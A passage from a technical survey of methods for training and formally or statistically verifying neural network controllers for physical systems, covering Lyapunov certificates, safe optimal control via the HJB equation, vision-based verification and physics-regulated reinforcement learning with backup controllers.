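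They also found that the verification code of DITL, a 2023 method, had skipped part of the box for a six-variable aircraft. After they corrected the code, DITL could no longer train a controller for the aircraft.

### Adding the verifier's boxes to the training set

Removing counterexamples can leave the verifier's bounds loose, which is why such proofs can take hours. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents CT-BaB, a method that trains on the bounds by differentiating them. Verified safe reinforcement learning does this too, but CT-BaB covers all time by checking a single step from every state in the region.

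A bound computed over the whole region would be far too loose to guide training, so CT-BaB trains on small boxes that together cover the region. After each pass through the data, it halves every box it cannot yet verify, along the axis that gives the lowest loss. For the planar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million. At the end of training, the bounds proved the condition on 95.6% of the boxes without further splitting. The verifier then starts from these boxes instead of splitting the region from scratch.

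The Lyapunov condition is trivial to satisfy if V is so large that almost no state lies in the certified set. Shi and colleagues therefore add a penalty when too few randomly chosen states have V below ρ.

| System | Yang and colleagues: proof time | CT-BaB: proof from scratch | CT-BaB: proof from training boxes | Certified region, relative to Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, weak motor | 25 s | 12 s | 2.2 s | 2.4 times |
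| Path tracking, narrow steering | 34 s | 17 s | 3.6 s | 1.3 times |
| Planar quadrotor | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s | 16 times |
| Planar quadrotor, laser sensor | 8.9 h | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 164 times |

On the hardest system, even with training on bounds, the proof finished within the 12-hour limit only when the verifier also received the training boxes.

### Stage one: a box that grows

Yang et al. and Shi et al. both choose the box before training, and no certified region can extend beyond it. The two-stage method adjusts the box during training.

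For example, the double integrator is a mass on a line whose acceleration is the control input, limited to 1 in magnitude. Training starts with positions and velocities between −1 and 1. A mass at position 0.9 with velocity 0.9 needs at least 0.9²/2 ≈ 0.4 units to stop, so it passes 1.3 before it turns back. It can still reach the target, but a method with a fixed box cannot certify this starting state because the trajectory leaves the box.

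The two-stage method regularly simulates trajectories from inside its current estimate of the region. It sets the box to contain every state that the converging trajectories visit, then enlarges it by a constant factor. If no trajectory converges for a long time, it enlarges the box anyway. For the double integrator, the final box covered positions up to 27.6 and speeds up to 9.6.

Random sampling in a large box rarely hits the region to be estimated. For the cart-pole, the final region fills less than 1% of the box. Training needs states from both inside and outside the region, because using only outside states would shrink the estimate towards the target, and using only inside states would do nothing to enlarge it. The function V plays the role of Zubov's W, so it should be below 1 inside the region and close to 1 outside. The method uses gradients to move one batch of samples to states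 where V is below a level just under 1, and another to states where V is as close to 1 as possible.

The loss for this stage has five parts:

- the squared residual of Zubov's equation, with the controller held fixed
- the squared difference between V(x) and an estimate from a short simulation
- the rate at which V changes along trajectories, which training lowers by adjusting only the controller
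- a penalty if V at the target is not close to zero
- the squared difference between V and 1 on the edge of a box twice as large

The second part avoids long simulations. The exact solution is V(x) = tanh(a·C(x)), where C(x) is the total cost of the trajectory from x and a is a constant. Computing C directly would require simulating until the system converges, so the method simulates only about 0.05 seconds and uses V to estimate the remaining cost. For example, suppose a is 1 and V is 0.76 at the end of the short simulation. Since tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, the remaining cost is about 1. If the simulated part adds a cost of 0.05, V at the start should be tanh(1.05) ≈ 0.78.

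The controller's design guarantees two further properties. A tanh function keeps the input within its limit, and a constant shift makes the output at the target exactly the input that holds the system there. Some earlier continuous-time methods did not guarantee the second property. One published controller for the double integrator outputs 0.37 at the target instead of 0, so the mass does not stay there and the stability theorem does not apply.

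### Stage two: removing violations

Stage two considers states where V lies between a low level c₁, just above its value at the target, and a high level c₂. It searches for states that maximise

min(rate of change of V, V − c₁, c₂ − V).

A positive result indicates a counterexample. For instance, if V is 0.5 and rising at a rate of 0.2, and the levels are 0.01 and 0.99, the result is 0.2. The training loss is the rate of change of V at the stored counterexamples where that rate is positive. Two further terms keep V near its previous value at the target and near 1 at the edge of the box, so that removing violations doesn't distort the region. Training stops when the search has found no counterexamples for a set number of rounds, and the verifier runs only after that.

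The cart-pole and the planar quadrotor needed both stages. No run produced a working result with random sampling or without stage one. After stage one alone, all simulated trajectories converged, but the gradient search still found violations.

### What the verifier proves, and how fast

As in the work of Liu, Meng and colleagues, the verifier must show that V decreases wherever it is between c₁ and c₂. Here the set V ≤ c₂ may touch the edge of the box, as long as the system moves inwards there. Without a separate local proof of convergence to the target, the guarantee is only that trajectories enter the set V ≤ c₁ and stay there. But this set is small, at most 0.08% of the region in the systems with a full proof.

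Earlier methods found the largest provable level by bisection, with a complete verification run for each candidate. The two-stage method adjusts the levels during a single run. When the verifier finds a counterexample, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ to exclude the counterexample. The boxes it has already verified stay verified because the condition now covers fewer states.

The table gives the average size of the region over five training runs. The input limits for the pendulum are multiples of the largest torque that gravity exerts on it. For path tracking, l is the vehicle's length and v its speed.

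| System | State variables | Input limit | Best earlier region | Two-stage region | Time, α,β-CROWN | Time, dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 1 | 20 | 58 | 3.9 s | 10.9 h |
| Double integrator | 2 | 1 | 130 | 303 | 3.0 s | 359 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 8.15 | 488 | 2,947 | 3.6 s | 1,480 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 1.02 | 306 | 1,169 | 3.9 s | 1,709 s |
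| Path tracking, wide steering | 2 | 1.68 l/v | 24 | 122 | 3.8 s | 114 s |
| Path tracking, narrow steering | 2 | l/v | 15 | 74 | 3.7 s | 142 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 30 | 0.93 | 306 | 21 h | no result |
| PVTOL aircraft | 6 | its weight, per thruster | 50 | 19,100 | no full proof | – |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.25 times its weight, per rotor | 45 | 6.6 million | no full proof | – |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 10 | – | 43,100 | no full proof | – |
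| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 3 times hovering thrust, per rotor | – | 1.2 billion | no full proof | – |

On the systems with two variables, α,β-CROWN was between 30 and 10,000 times as fast as the SMT solver dReal. Using α,β-CROWN required new linear bounds for the derivatives of tanh and sigmoid, because the continuous-time condition contains the gradient of V.

The largest gains in volume are less dramatic than they look. For the planar quadrotor, a factor of 150,000 in six dimensions is a factor of about 7 along each axis. Much of the gain comes from the larger box. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, the cart-pole's box had a volume of 16, so no region inside it could have a volume near 306. The pendulum's final box extends to about 30 radians, nearly five turns, so the measured area may count some physical positions more than once.

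The largest regions also have the weakest evidence. For the systems with six variables, a gradient search found no violations, but this doesn't prove there are none. For the planar quadrotor, the verifier took 58 hours to prove only that the system never leaves the set V ≤ 0.2. For the quadrotor with 12 variables, a million simulated trajectories converged, but longer searches found states where V rises, so V is not a valid certificate there.

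The two-stage method also loses the benefit of training on bounds. Its cart-pole proof took 21 hours, while CT-BaB's proof for a much smaller region took 2.7 seconds. The difference is not due to training alone, because CT-BaB works in discrete time, where the condition is easier to bound.

### Building part of the certificate into the network

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use networks for V that are zero at the target and positive elsewhere, whatever their weights. The most successful type, the PLNet, computes

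V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where G is a network that changes the distance between any two points by a factor between μ and ν. V therefore lies between ½μ²‖x‖² and ½ν²‖x‖². With μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, it is between 0.125 and 2 times the squared distance from the target. Only the decrease of V along trajectories then needs a proof, which comes from a mixed-integer solver.

The PLNet's upper bound on V probably contributes more to its success than guaranteed positivity, because the bound prevents very elongated regions. In single runs on a pendulum, lowering ν from 2 to 1 increased the final certified area from 558 to 1,511. Guaranteed positivity does not explain the success, since Yang and colleagues had already ensured it by adding a term that grows with distance, and an ordinary network with such a term had the smallest average regions in this comparison.

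After training, Ledesma Martin and Pauli enlarge the region without changing the networks. The solver checks one square ring after another around the original box until a check fails. On the pendulum, whose motor is eight times as strong as gravity, the region's average area grew from 132 to 821 with a PLNet and from 60 to 324 with a plain quadratic function. On path tracking, the average area after expansion was 24 with the PLNet and 56 with the quadratic function. Both systems have only two variables, and the proof leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target.

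### Certified controllers from data

All these proofs assume that we know the equations of motion. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) instead assume that the system has the form ẋ = A·Z(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions, such as x₁, u and x₁x₂, and the matrix A is unknown. They compute A from measured states, inputs and rates of change, then train a controller and a Lyapunov function on counterexamples.

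The proof applies to the real system only if three assumptions hold:

- **The list Z contains every function in the true dynamics.** Extra functions do no harm, but a missing friction term would invalidate the proof.
- **The data are varied enough to determine A.** Suppose the true system is ẋ = 2x + u, and all the data come from runs with u = −x. The measurements then show ẋ = x, which fits ẋ = 3x + 2u equally well. More samples from the same controller would not help.
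- **The errors in the measured rates of change stay within a known bound.** With exact data, A is exact. With errors, many matrices fit the data, and V has to fall for all of them. A larger bound makes this harder to achieve, while a bound that is too small may exclude the true system.

Hu and colleagues tested the method with exact data on a chaotic system, using 300 samples, and on a magnet that levitates an iron ball, using 50. For both, dReal proved the Lyapunov conditions outside a small ball around the target. Inside the small ball, the argument needs a bound on the second derivatives of the dynamics, and they estimate that bound by taking the largest value at sampled points. The true maximum may be higher, and for the magnet the argument would fail if it were more than about 1.5 times the estimate. They also sample only inside the small ball, although the argument needs the bound in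 a larger one. Their stability result near the target is therefore not fully proved, even if all three assumptions hold.

### Stability and safety

A certified set V ≤ c keeps the system safe only if it contains no unsafe state, so a verifier must also show that V > c on the entire unsafe set. The toy car's V = x² fails this check whenever the set includes the car's starting states.

A larger region of attraction can make safety harder to establish. The final box for the planar quadrotor in the two-stage experiments reaches 13.2 metres below the hovering height. A trajectory that drops ten metres and then recovers satisfies the stability theorem, but a drone hovering at five metres would hit the ground. For the quadrotor with the laser sensor, Shi and colleagues use a box that keeps the drone within 0.1 metres of its cruising height, and the ground is a metre below. That certificate also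 rules out hitting the ground, but it covers a far smaller region.

A safe system may also fail to converge. Zhao and colleagues proved that their car never strays more than 5 units from its line, but in simulation it stayed far from the line instead of settling on it. They then added loss terms that make the system stand still at the target and keep moving everywhere else. In simulation, the retrained car followed the line closely, but the barrier function proves only that it stays within 5 units of it.

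## Safe optimal control from a learned value function, with a statistical guarantee

Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues used the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation to find controllers with the lowest cost, but their problems contained no obstacles. Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control*, also require that the system never enter an unsafe set. They train one network for both aims, then use simulated runs to bound the share of starting states from which the controller fails. This bound is weaker than a proof for every state, but the number of runs needed does not grow with the number of state variables.

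Tayal and colleagues want to avoid two drawbacks of existing methods. Constrained reinforcement learning performs well but treats safety only as a soft constraint. Barrier functions and reachability analysis give rigorous guarantees but often neglect performance, so the controllers are overly cautious.

### Turning the constraint into a budget

Let g(x) be positive in the unsafe set and negative outside it. For an obstacle, g can be the depth inside it, or minus the distance from it. The task is to find the lowest cost from state x at time t,

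V(t, x) = min over u of [∫ ℓ(x(s)) ds + φ(x(T))],

where the integral runs from t to the final time T, and g(x(s)) ≤ 0 must hold throughout. ℓ is the cost per unit of time and φ a cost on the final state.

This function is hard to learn because it has a jump. V is infinite at states from which no control input can keep the system safe, so it jumps at the edge of the region where safety is possible. A network can't reproduce such a jump, and accuracy matters most at that edge.

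The "epigraph form" avoids the jump by giving the controller a cost budget z. It defines a new function,

V̂(t, x, z) = min over u of max(total cost − z, largest g along the trajectory).

V̂ is at most zero exactly when some control keeps the system safe and the cost at or below z. The lowest safe cost V is therefore the smallest z for which V̂ ≤ 0.

Suppose a robot can take a direct route that costs 4 but cuts 0.5 metres into an obstacle, or a detour that costs 7 and clears it by 0.3 metres.

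| Budget z | Direct route | Detour | V̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | max(−2, 0.5) = 0.5 | max(1, −0.3) = 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | max(−3, 0.5) = 0.5 | max(0, −0.3) = 0 | 0 |
| 10 | max(−6, 0.5) = 0.5 | max(−3, −0.3) = −0.3 | −0.3 |

The smallest budget that works is 7, the cost of the detour. If the detour were closed, V̂ would stay at 0.5 however large the budget, instead of becoming infinite. With a budget of 10, cost no longer affects the maximum, and minimising V̂ means keeping as far from the obstacle as possible. V̂ therefore gives a pure safety controller when the budget z is large, and the lowest-cost safe controller when z is the smallest budget that works.

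*Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) has since applied this form to groups of agents.

### The equation and the training

The budget becomes one more state variable, which falls as the system incurs cost: ż = −ℓ(x). Over a short time dt, the worst outcome is either the present value of g or whatever lies ahead:

V̂(t, x, z) = max(g(x), min over u of V̂(t + dt, x + f(x, u)dt, z − ℓ(x)dt)).

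As dt shrinks to zero, this turns into a form of the HJB equation:

max(∂V̂/∂t + min over u of [∇ₓV̂ · f(x, u)] − ℓ(x)·∂V̂/∂z, g(x) − V̂) = 0.

If the worst moment is still to come, the first term is zero and V̂ stays constant along the best trajectory. If the worst moment is now, V̂ equals g(x). At the final time, V̂ is the larger of φ(x) − z and g(x).

The traditional way to solve such an equation is on a grid. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) consider this impractical beyond about five state variables. With 100 points per axis, a system with eight state variables and a budget, which adds a ninth axis, needs 10¹⁸ grid points.

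DeepReach, a 2021 method by Bansal and Tomlin, instead trains a network with sine activations on an equation of this type. Tayal and colleagues take the same physics-informed approach. As with Zubov's equation, the loss penalises the residual at sampled points, each now consisting of a time, a state and a budget. The condition at the final time fixes the solution. DeepReach starts training near that time, where the solution is almost known, and gradually includes earlier times.

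The controller uses the gradient of the trained network V̂ to choose the input u that minimizes ∇ₓV̂ · f(x, u), so that V̂ falls as fast as possible. For a robot with ẋ = u and a speed limit of 1, a gradient of (3, −4) gives the input (−0.6, 0.8). The budget is the smallest z for which V̂ ≤ 0, which is easy to find with a one-dimensional search because V̂ never rises as z increases.

### A correction from held-out runs

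The network only approximates the true value function, so a state where it outputs −0.01 may be unsafe. The remedy is to trust only states where the learned V̂ is at most some negative level δ. Conformal prediction can choose δ using data held out from training. It scores each held-out case, here by how badly the simulated run went, and uses the sorted scores to bound the score of a new case.

To test a level δ, one draws N states at random from the region it defines, simulates the controller from each and counts the failures k. Lin and Bansal choose a failure rate ε and a small number β such that

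Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, where i runs from 0 to k.

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε. If that chance is at most β, then with confidence 1 − β the true rate is no higher than ε.

With no failures, the formula reduces to (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. For a failure rate of 1% and a confidence of 99.9%, this becomes 0.99^N ≤ 0.001. The left-hand side is 0.001003 for N = 687 and 0.000993 for N = 688, so 688 runs without a failure are enough, whether the system has 2 state variables or 20. If one run fails, the same claim requires 920 runs in total.

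The 1% is the largest share of the region from which the controller may fail. The 99.9% is the confidence in that limit, which is below 100% because a random sample of 688 states might miss the states from which the controller fails.

If the region fails the test, one can lower δ and try again, but each attempt raises the chance that at least one claim is false. After 50 tests at 99.9% confidence each, that chance may be as high as 5%. Lin and Bansal set β to 10⁻¹⁶, which keeps it negligible even after thousands of attempts. For a failure rate of 1%, this raises the number of runs only from 688 to 3,666.

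Tayal and colleagues also bound the loss of performance statistically. For each starting state, they compare the cost the network predicts with the cost the controller incurs in simulation. With 999 held-out starting states, for example, the 990th smallest difference bounds the difference at a new starting state with a probability of 99%. This checks the controller against the network's prediction, which may itself be far from the true optimum. Liu's deterministic bounds for the ordinary HJB equation do cover the distance from the optimum at every state in the verified region.

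### Results in up to 20 dimensions

Tayal and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems: a boat in a river current (2 state variables), a vehicle that follows a moving target past obstacles (8), and a group of five robots with separate goals (20). They compared controllers by the share of runs that stay safe and by total cost. Neither measure is enough alone, because a robot can stay safe by never moving or shorten its route by driving through obstacles. They conclude that their method produces controllers that do well on both, even for the larger systems. *A Robust Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control* (Tayal, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to uncertain conditions and adds hardware experiments.

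Lin and Bansal's experiments show how much the statistical correction shrinks the certified region. They cover only safety or reaching a target, without a running cost. In one, three cars drive at constant speed and must not collide, which gives nine state variables. When Lin and Bansal tolerated no failures in the sample, they could certify 56% of the state region as 99.999% safe. Tolerating some failures raised the certified share to 81%, at 99.974% safety, because a few isolated errors in the network no longer ruled out a quarter of the region.

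They then retrained the network to predict how the controller's own runs turn out. The training loss gives overly cautious errors a weight of only 0.001, so training concentrates on states that the network wrongly marks as safe. Retraining changes which states the network marks as safe but doesn't change the controller. The table gives the share of the state region certified as 99.99% safe.

| System | State variables | Before retraining (%) | After retraining (%) |
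|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 78.2 | 80.0 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 33.4 | 36.6 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 19 |

In the last case, the original network was useless for identifying safe starting states, although its controller could land the rocket from a fifth of the region.

### What the probability ranges over

The probability is over starting states drawn from a distribution that the designer chooses, such as the uniform distribution over the certified region. The failures may all lie in one small part of this region, such as fast approaches to the corner of an obstacle. If the controller fails from every state in a part that fills 0.1% of the region, 688 random starts have a 50% chance of missing that part. A vehicle that starts 10% of its trips there then fails on 10% of its trips, even though the 1% bound is correct.

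Comparing the two distributions partly solves this problem. If no part of the region is more than five times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most five times the bound. A verifier's proof doesn't require this comparison because it covers the whole region, including the pocket.

The bound also covers complete runs from a fresh start up to time T. It does not apply separately to each state along the way, and it does not protect against an opponent who chooses a bad starting state. However, the controller can be of any size, and the simulator can be a program that no verifier could analyse.

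### Controllers that see through a camera

Nearly all the controllers so far read the state directly, but many real ones receive images. In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) explain that this makes proof hard because vision networks can have billions of parameters and the image depends on the camera, the weather and the light as well as the state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes that no interpretable equation maps a physical state to an image, so a verifier has no equation through which to propagate states.

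Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, replace the camera with a generator, a network that turns a state and ten other numbers into an image of 8 × 16 grey pixels. The ten numbers, each between −1 and 1, represent everything else that affects the image, such as lighting and road texture. For each of two simulators, they trained a generator on 20,000 images labelled with their states. They adapted the driving generator to a physical model car using 400 hand-labelled photographs.

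The generator, controller and dynamics form one closed loop, which the verifier α,β-CROWN can analyse. For a given starting state, it bounds every state the vehicle can reach within K steps, whatever values the ten numbers take at each step. This part is a proof, and it covers the worst combination of conditions that the generator can represent.

The starting states are sampled. Ma and colleagues drew 2,000 of them and counted those for which the proof succeeded. With confidence 1 − η, the probability that a new start is safe is at least

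(share of starts proved) − √(ln(2/η)/(2N)).

For N = 2,000 and 99.9% confidence, the subtracted term is 0.044, so even a perfect score guarantees only 95.6%. The formula that Lin and Bansal use would give 99.65% from the same score, because it gives a tighter bound when failures are rare. The published guarantees are therefore looser than the data require. Any start that the verifier can't prove safe also counts as a failure, even if no crash is possible from it.

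A third element is the theorem's assumption that, for every state and condition, every real image lies within a fixed distance of some image the generator can produce. This assumption is neither proved nor sampled in this way. Held-out images can support it but cannot establish it. For example, the assumption would fail when there is snow on the road if the training images contained none.

Training resembles that of Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, two of whom also worked on this method. It starts from a network that imitates a hand-tuned feedback law, and one loss term keeps the new controller close to it. The other uses the verifier's bounds on the distance from the centre of the lane after K steps:

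L_safety = (|upper bound| + |lower bound|)/(K − 1).

If the vehicle can be anywhere between −0.3 and 0.5 after 11 steps, the loss is 0.8/10 = 0.08. Training increases K in stages and returns most often to the starts with the worst bounds.

Ma and colleagues tested their controllers on aircraft taxiing and lane following in simulators, and on lane following with the model car. The safety requirement was to stay within a fixed distance of the centre line. Their controllers had considerably higher guaranteed probabilities of safety than three baselines, including the earlier method of Wu and colleagues. In 100 simulated runs of 200 steps each, they also followed the line about as well as controllers trained with reinforcement learning. The conference version, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), adds a simulated drone that avoids obstacles.

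### How far full proof now reaches with images

Safety proofs that cover every starting state are becoming possible for small problems. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) study a car that must brake before a stationary obstacle. The state has only two variables, distance (up to 60 metres) and speed (up to 30 metres per second), and the camera images are 32 × 32 pixels. They divide the starting states into 10,000 cells and search each cell for a failing run. If they find none, they try to prove the whole cell safe for every image the generator can produce.

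An earlier method by Cai, Fan and Bak had left 38% of the cells undecided.

| Image generator | Method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failing run | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

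The verifier produced most of the new greyscale proofs by working backwards. It computes which states could still lead to a crash in the remaining time, then shows that the car cannot be in any of them. For the colour images, the team had so far analysed only three of the undecided cells.

Most of the 3,464 failing cells would fail under any controller. The car can slow down by at most 7.93 m/s², so it needs 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. If a crash means reaching the obstacle, no controller can prevent one from about 32% of the starting states. The controller fails in 34.6% of the cells, and a cell counts as failing if even one state in it leads to a crash.

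Akinwande and colleagues also made each extra input to their colour generator a physical quantity with a stated range, so the proof applies to known conditions. In the generators that Ma and colleagues trained, the ten extra inputs have no direct physical meaning, so nobody can say which weather a proof covers. The colour generator also reproduces held-out frames better than the earlier one, with a structural similarity of 0.82 against 0.49, where 1 means identical. However, the proofs hold for the generator, no theorem connects the generator to the camera, and the frames came from a simulator.

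One can also leave images out of the proof by using "perception contracts", described by Mitra and colleagues, which limit how far the vision network's estimate may be from the true state. A verifier proves the system safe for any network that meets the contract. Whether the actual network meets it can't be proved, because the contract refers to the true state behind each image, so researchers measure how often it does on labelled images. They have used such contracts to find ranges of daylight and sun angle in which an automated landing is safe.

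Changing conditions are a problem for all these guarantees. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, model the vision network's errors with ranges of probabilities instead of single values. They then check how well those ranges fit data from the new conditions and adjust the guarantee accordingly. For example, if a vehicle moved from a sunny test track to a foggy road, its guarantee would be weaker but still apply.

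## Phy-DRL: building a physical model into reinforcement learning

The methods based on Zubov's equation put the equations of motion into the training loss, whereas Phy-DRL (physics-regulated deep reinforcement learning) uses a physical model in the control law, the reward and the connections of the networks. A rough linear model is enough. Hongpeng Cao, Yanbing Mao, Lui Sha and Marco Caccamo introduced the method in *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and described its safety guarantee as mathematically provable. The guarantee depends on how far the real system departs from the linear model. Mao and Sha later tested a Phy-DRL controller trained in a simulator on a real robot and found that it was not reliably safe. Their newer work adds a backup controller.

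### A linear law plus a learned correction

Near its target state, a robot or vehicle often behaves almost linearly. Engineers can then write the next state s' as

s' = As + Bu + f(s, u),

where A and B are known matrices and the remainder f contains everything the linear model leaves out, such as friction, gusts and curved relations. For a cart-pole, the linear model replaces sin θ with the angle θ itself. This overstates gravity's pull on the pole by 0.7% at 0.2 radians and by more than 11% at 0.8 radians, so f grows as the pole tilts.

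Classical control theory supplies a linear law u = Fs that works well for the model but ignores f. Phy-DRL adds a correction c(s) from a neural network, which reinforcement learning trains:

u = Fs + c(s).

This arrangement is called residual control. COCKTAIL multiplies its experts' outputs by learned weights, so it can do nothing in a state where they all output zero, whereas an added correction still works there. Residual control also gives training a reasonable starting point, because the linear law already provides part of the control. Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) note in *Real-DRL* that most earlier residual methods aimed at stability. The exception they cite aimed at safety, but its nonlinear model was too hard to analyse for a verifiable guarantee.

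### A reward measured against the linear model

The safety limits form a box, for example a maximum cart position and a maximum pole angle. Phy-DRL looks for an ellipsoid inside this box, written V(s) ≤ 1 with V(s) = sᵀPs, that the system never leaves. A convex optimisation program finds the matrices P and F together, such that the linear law shrinks V by a fixed factor α below 1 whenever the linear model is exact. With Ā = A + BF, this means

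V(Ās) ≤ αV(s).

The main part of the reward compares this prediction with the state the system actually reaches:

r = V(Ās) − V(s').

A second part rewards the task itself, such as saving energy. The safety condition follows in one line. If the current state is in the ellipsoid, then

V(s') = V(Ās) − r ≤ αV(s) − r ≤ α − r.

So V(s') is at most 1 whenever r ≥ α − 1. If r meets this condition at every step, the system never leaves the ellipsoid.

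For example, the system s' = 1.2s + u + f has one state variable and is safe when s is between −1 and 1. The control law u = −0.7s reduces the linear part to 0.5s. With V = s², α is 0.25, so r must be at least −0.75. From s = 1, the model predicts a next state of 0.5. If the correction and the remainder together push the state up by 0.4, it reaches 0.9 and r is 0.25 − 0.81 = −0.56, which meets the bound. If they push it up by 0.6, it reaches 1.1, which is outside the safe range, and r is −0.96, which is below the bound.

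Earlier methods rewarded the plain decrease V(s) − V(s'). In any one state, this reward and Phy-DRL's rank the possible next states in the same order. Phy-DRL's reward has the advantage that one fixed threshold, α − 1, separates certainly safe steps from the rest. Mao and colleagues add that designers had no systematic way to build such rewards from given safety limits, and Phy-DRL's optimisation program provides one.

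The ellipsoid leaves out the corners of the box, so the theorem does not cover starting states there. When there are many variables, the corners make up most of the box's volume.

### Where the unknown remainder enters

The condition r ≥ α − 1 doesn't mention f, which makes the theorem look independent of the model error. But r is computed from the measured next state, and

s' = Ās + Bc(s) + f(s, u),

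so f is hidden inside r. Nobody can evaluate r for a state without either visiting it or knowing f there.

We can turn this into a requirement on the model error. The square root of V acts like a length, so the length of s' is at most the length of Ās plus the length of Bc + f. The first is at most √α inside the ellipsoid. The system is therefore certain to stay inside if

√V(Bc + f) ≤ 1 − √α in every state of the ellipsoid.

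In the example, 1 − √α is 0.5. If |f| never exceeds 0.2, any correction of at most 0.3 in size is safe regardless of training, and clipping the network's output would enforce that limit. If |f| can reach 0.6, no limit on the correction's size is enough. The correction must then counteract f in every dangerous state, and whether it does depends on training. A weaker linear law leaves less room for the correction. With α = 0.81, the correction and f may add up to at most 0.1.

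Reinforcement learning maximises an average over many steps, but the theorem's condition must hold at every step. A controller whose r is −0.2 on average may still fall below −0.75 in some rarely visited state. The group's summary at the Technical University of Munich, *Safety Architectures towards Reliable Learning-based Controllers in CPS*, uses the phrase "safety and stability testing conditions". This is a fair description, because the theorem gives a condition that one can test in each state but doesn't show that a trained controller meets it everywhere, as a verifier's proof would. The theorem also covers only the sampling instants, not the motion between them.

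### Fixing connections that physics determines

The third part of Phy-DRL changes both the network that outputs the correction and the one that estimates future reward during training. The technique comes from *Phy-Taylor* (2022), which edits a network in two ways.

Link editing removes connections that contradict known physics and fixes the weights of connections that physics determines. Suppose a network predicts a car's position a tenth of a second from now. If the speed v is constant, the new position is p' = p + 0.1v, so the weights from p and v stay at 1 and 0.1 throughout training, and all other weights into that output stay at 0.

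Activation editing switches off the activation function for an output whose weights are all known. For example, with p = −2 and v = 1, the correct output is −1.9, but a ReLU would turn it into 0.

The networks also receive products of their inputs. Air drag grows with the square of the speed, so a network that receives v² as an input doesn't have to construct it from v. Shao lists avoiding spurious correlations as one aim of *Physics-Model-Based Neural Networks Redesign for CPS Learning and Control*, a research project on the same techniques. If two quantities are physically independent but happen to rise together in the training data, a network without a link between them can't learn the false connection. But the designer has to be right that they are independent, because training can't restore a missing link.

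*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a survey, argues that physics in the data, the architecture or the loss shifts a model's average behaviour but guarantees no single output. Link editing is an exception, since the predicted position above obeys its equation for every input. But obeying the equation doesn't ensure safety, because a car obeys the laws of motion even when it crashes. The derivation of Phy-DRL's safety condition doesn't use the edited links, so they can help training but add nothing to the guarantee.

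### From the simulator to a real robot

Cao and colleagues tested Phy-DRL on a cart-pole and a simulated four-legged robot. They report that it kept both systems safe where purely learned and purely model-based controllers did not, and that it needed far fewer trainable parameters and less training. These results support the idea that a correction can learn to counter f. But the controller trained on the simulator's f, which differs from a real robot's.

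Mao and colleagues measured the effect of this difference. They trained a Phy-DRL controller in a simulator for an A1, a four-legged robot, to walk at 0.6 metres per second with its body 0.24 metres above the ground. They varied the friction and delays at random during training to prepare the controller for reality. They then ran it on the real robot with a commanded speed of 0.35 metres per second. The controller did not stay within its safety limits, and neither did a second version that continued to learn on the robot. They had changed the speed deliberately to make the test harder, but they still conclude that Phy-DRL's guarantee is "only theoretically possible", because it assumes a manageable gap between simulator and reality.

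### Learning under a backup controller

The group responded by letting the controller learn on the real system with a simpler controller as a backup, as in the Simplex architecture. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) did this with a pretrained Phy-DRL controller. *Runtime Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on a cart-pole and two four-legged robots, and *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) applied it to rough terrain. Real-DRL is the most developed version and can also train a controller from scratch.

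Suppose we scale every safety limit to run from −1 to 1. The learned controller acts while the state is within a smaller box, say from −0.5 to 0.5. When the state reaches the edge of this box, the backup controller takes over and does the following:

1. It updates the linear model, A and B, from the latest sensor reading.
2. It sets a target part of the way back to the centre. If the robot's heading is at 0.5, the target might be 0.2.
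3. It solves a small optimisation problem for a linear law that leads to this target within the safety and actuator limits.
4. It applies this law for a set number of steps, then returns control to the learned controller.

The space between the two boxes allows for delays in computing, communication and the motors. Jäger and colleagues prove before deployment which states their fallback controllers can recover from. Real-DRL instead designs its backup control law during operation, so the law can suit the robot's current ground. This requires a fast solver, and Mao and colleagues wrote one in C for small onboard computers.

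The learned controller also trains on the backup's actions, which show how to recover from states near the limits. Such states are rare in ordinary data, so Real-DRL takes more of each training batch from the backup's runs as the robot gets closer to its limits. In a batch of five, for example, three samples come from the backup's runs and two from the learned controller's own when V = 0.5, and all five come from the backup's runs when V = 1.

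### How large the model error may be

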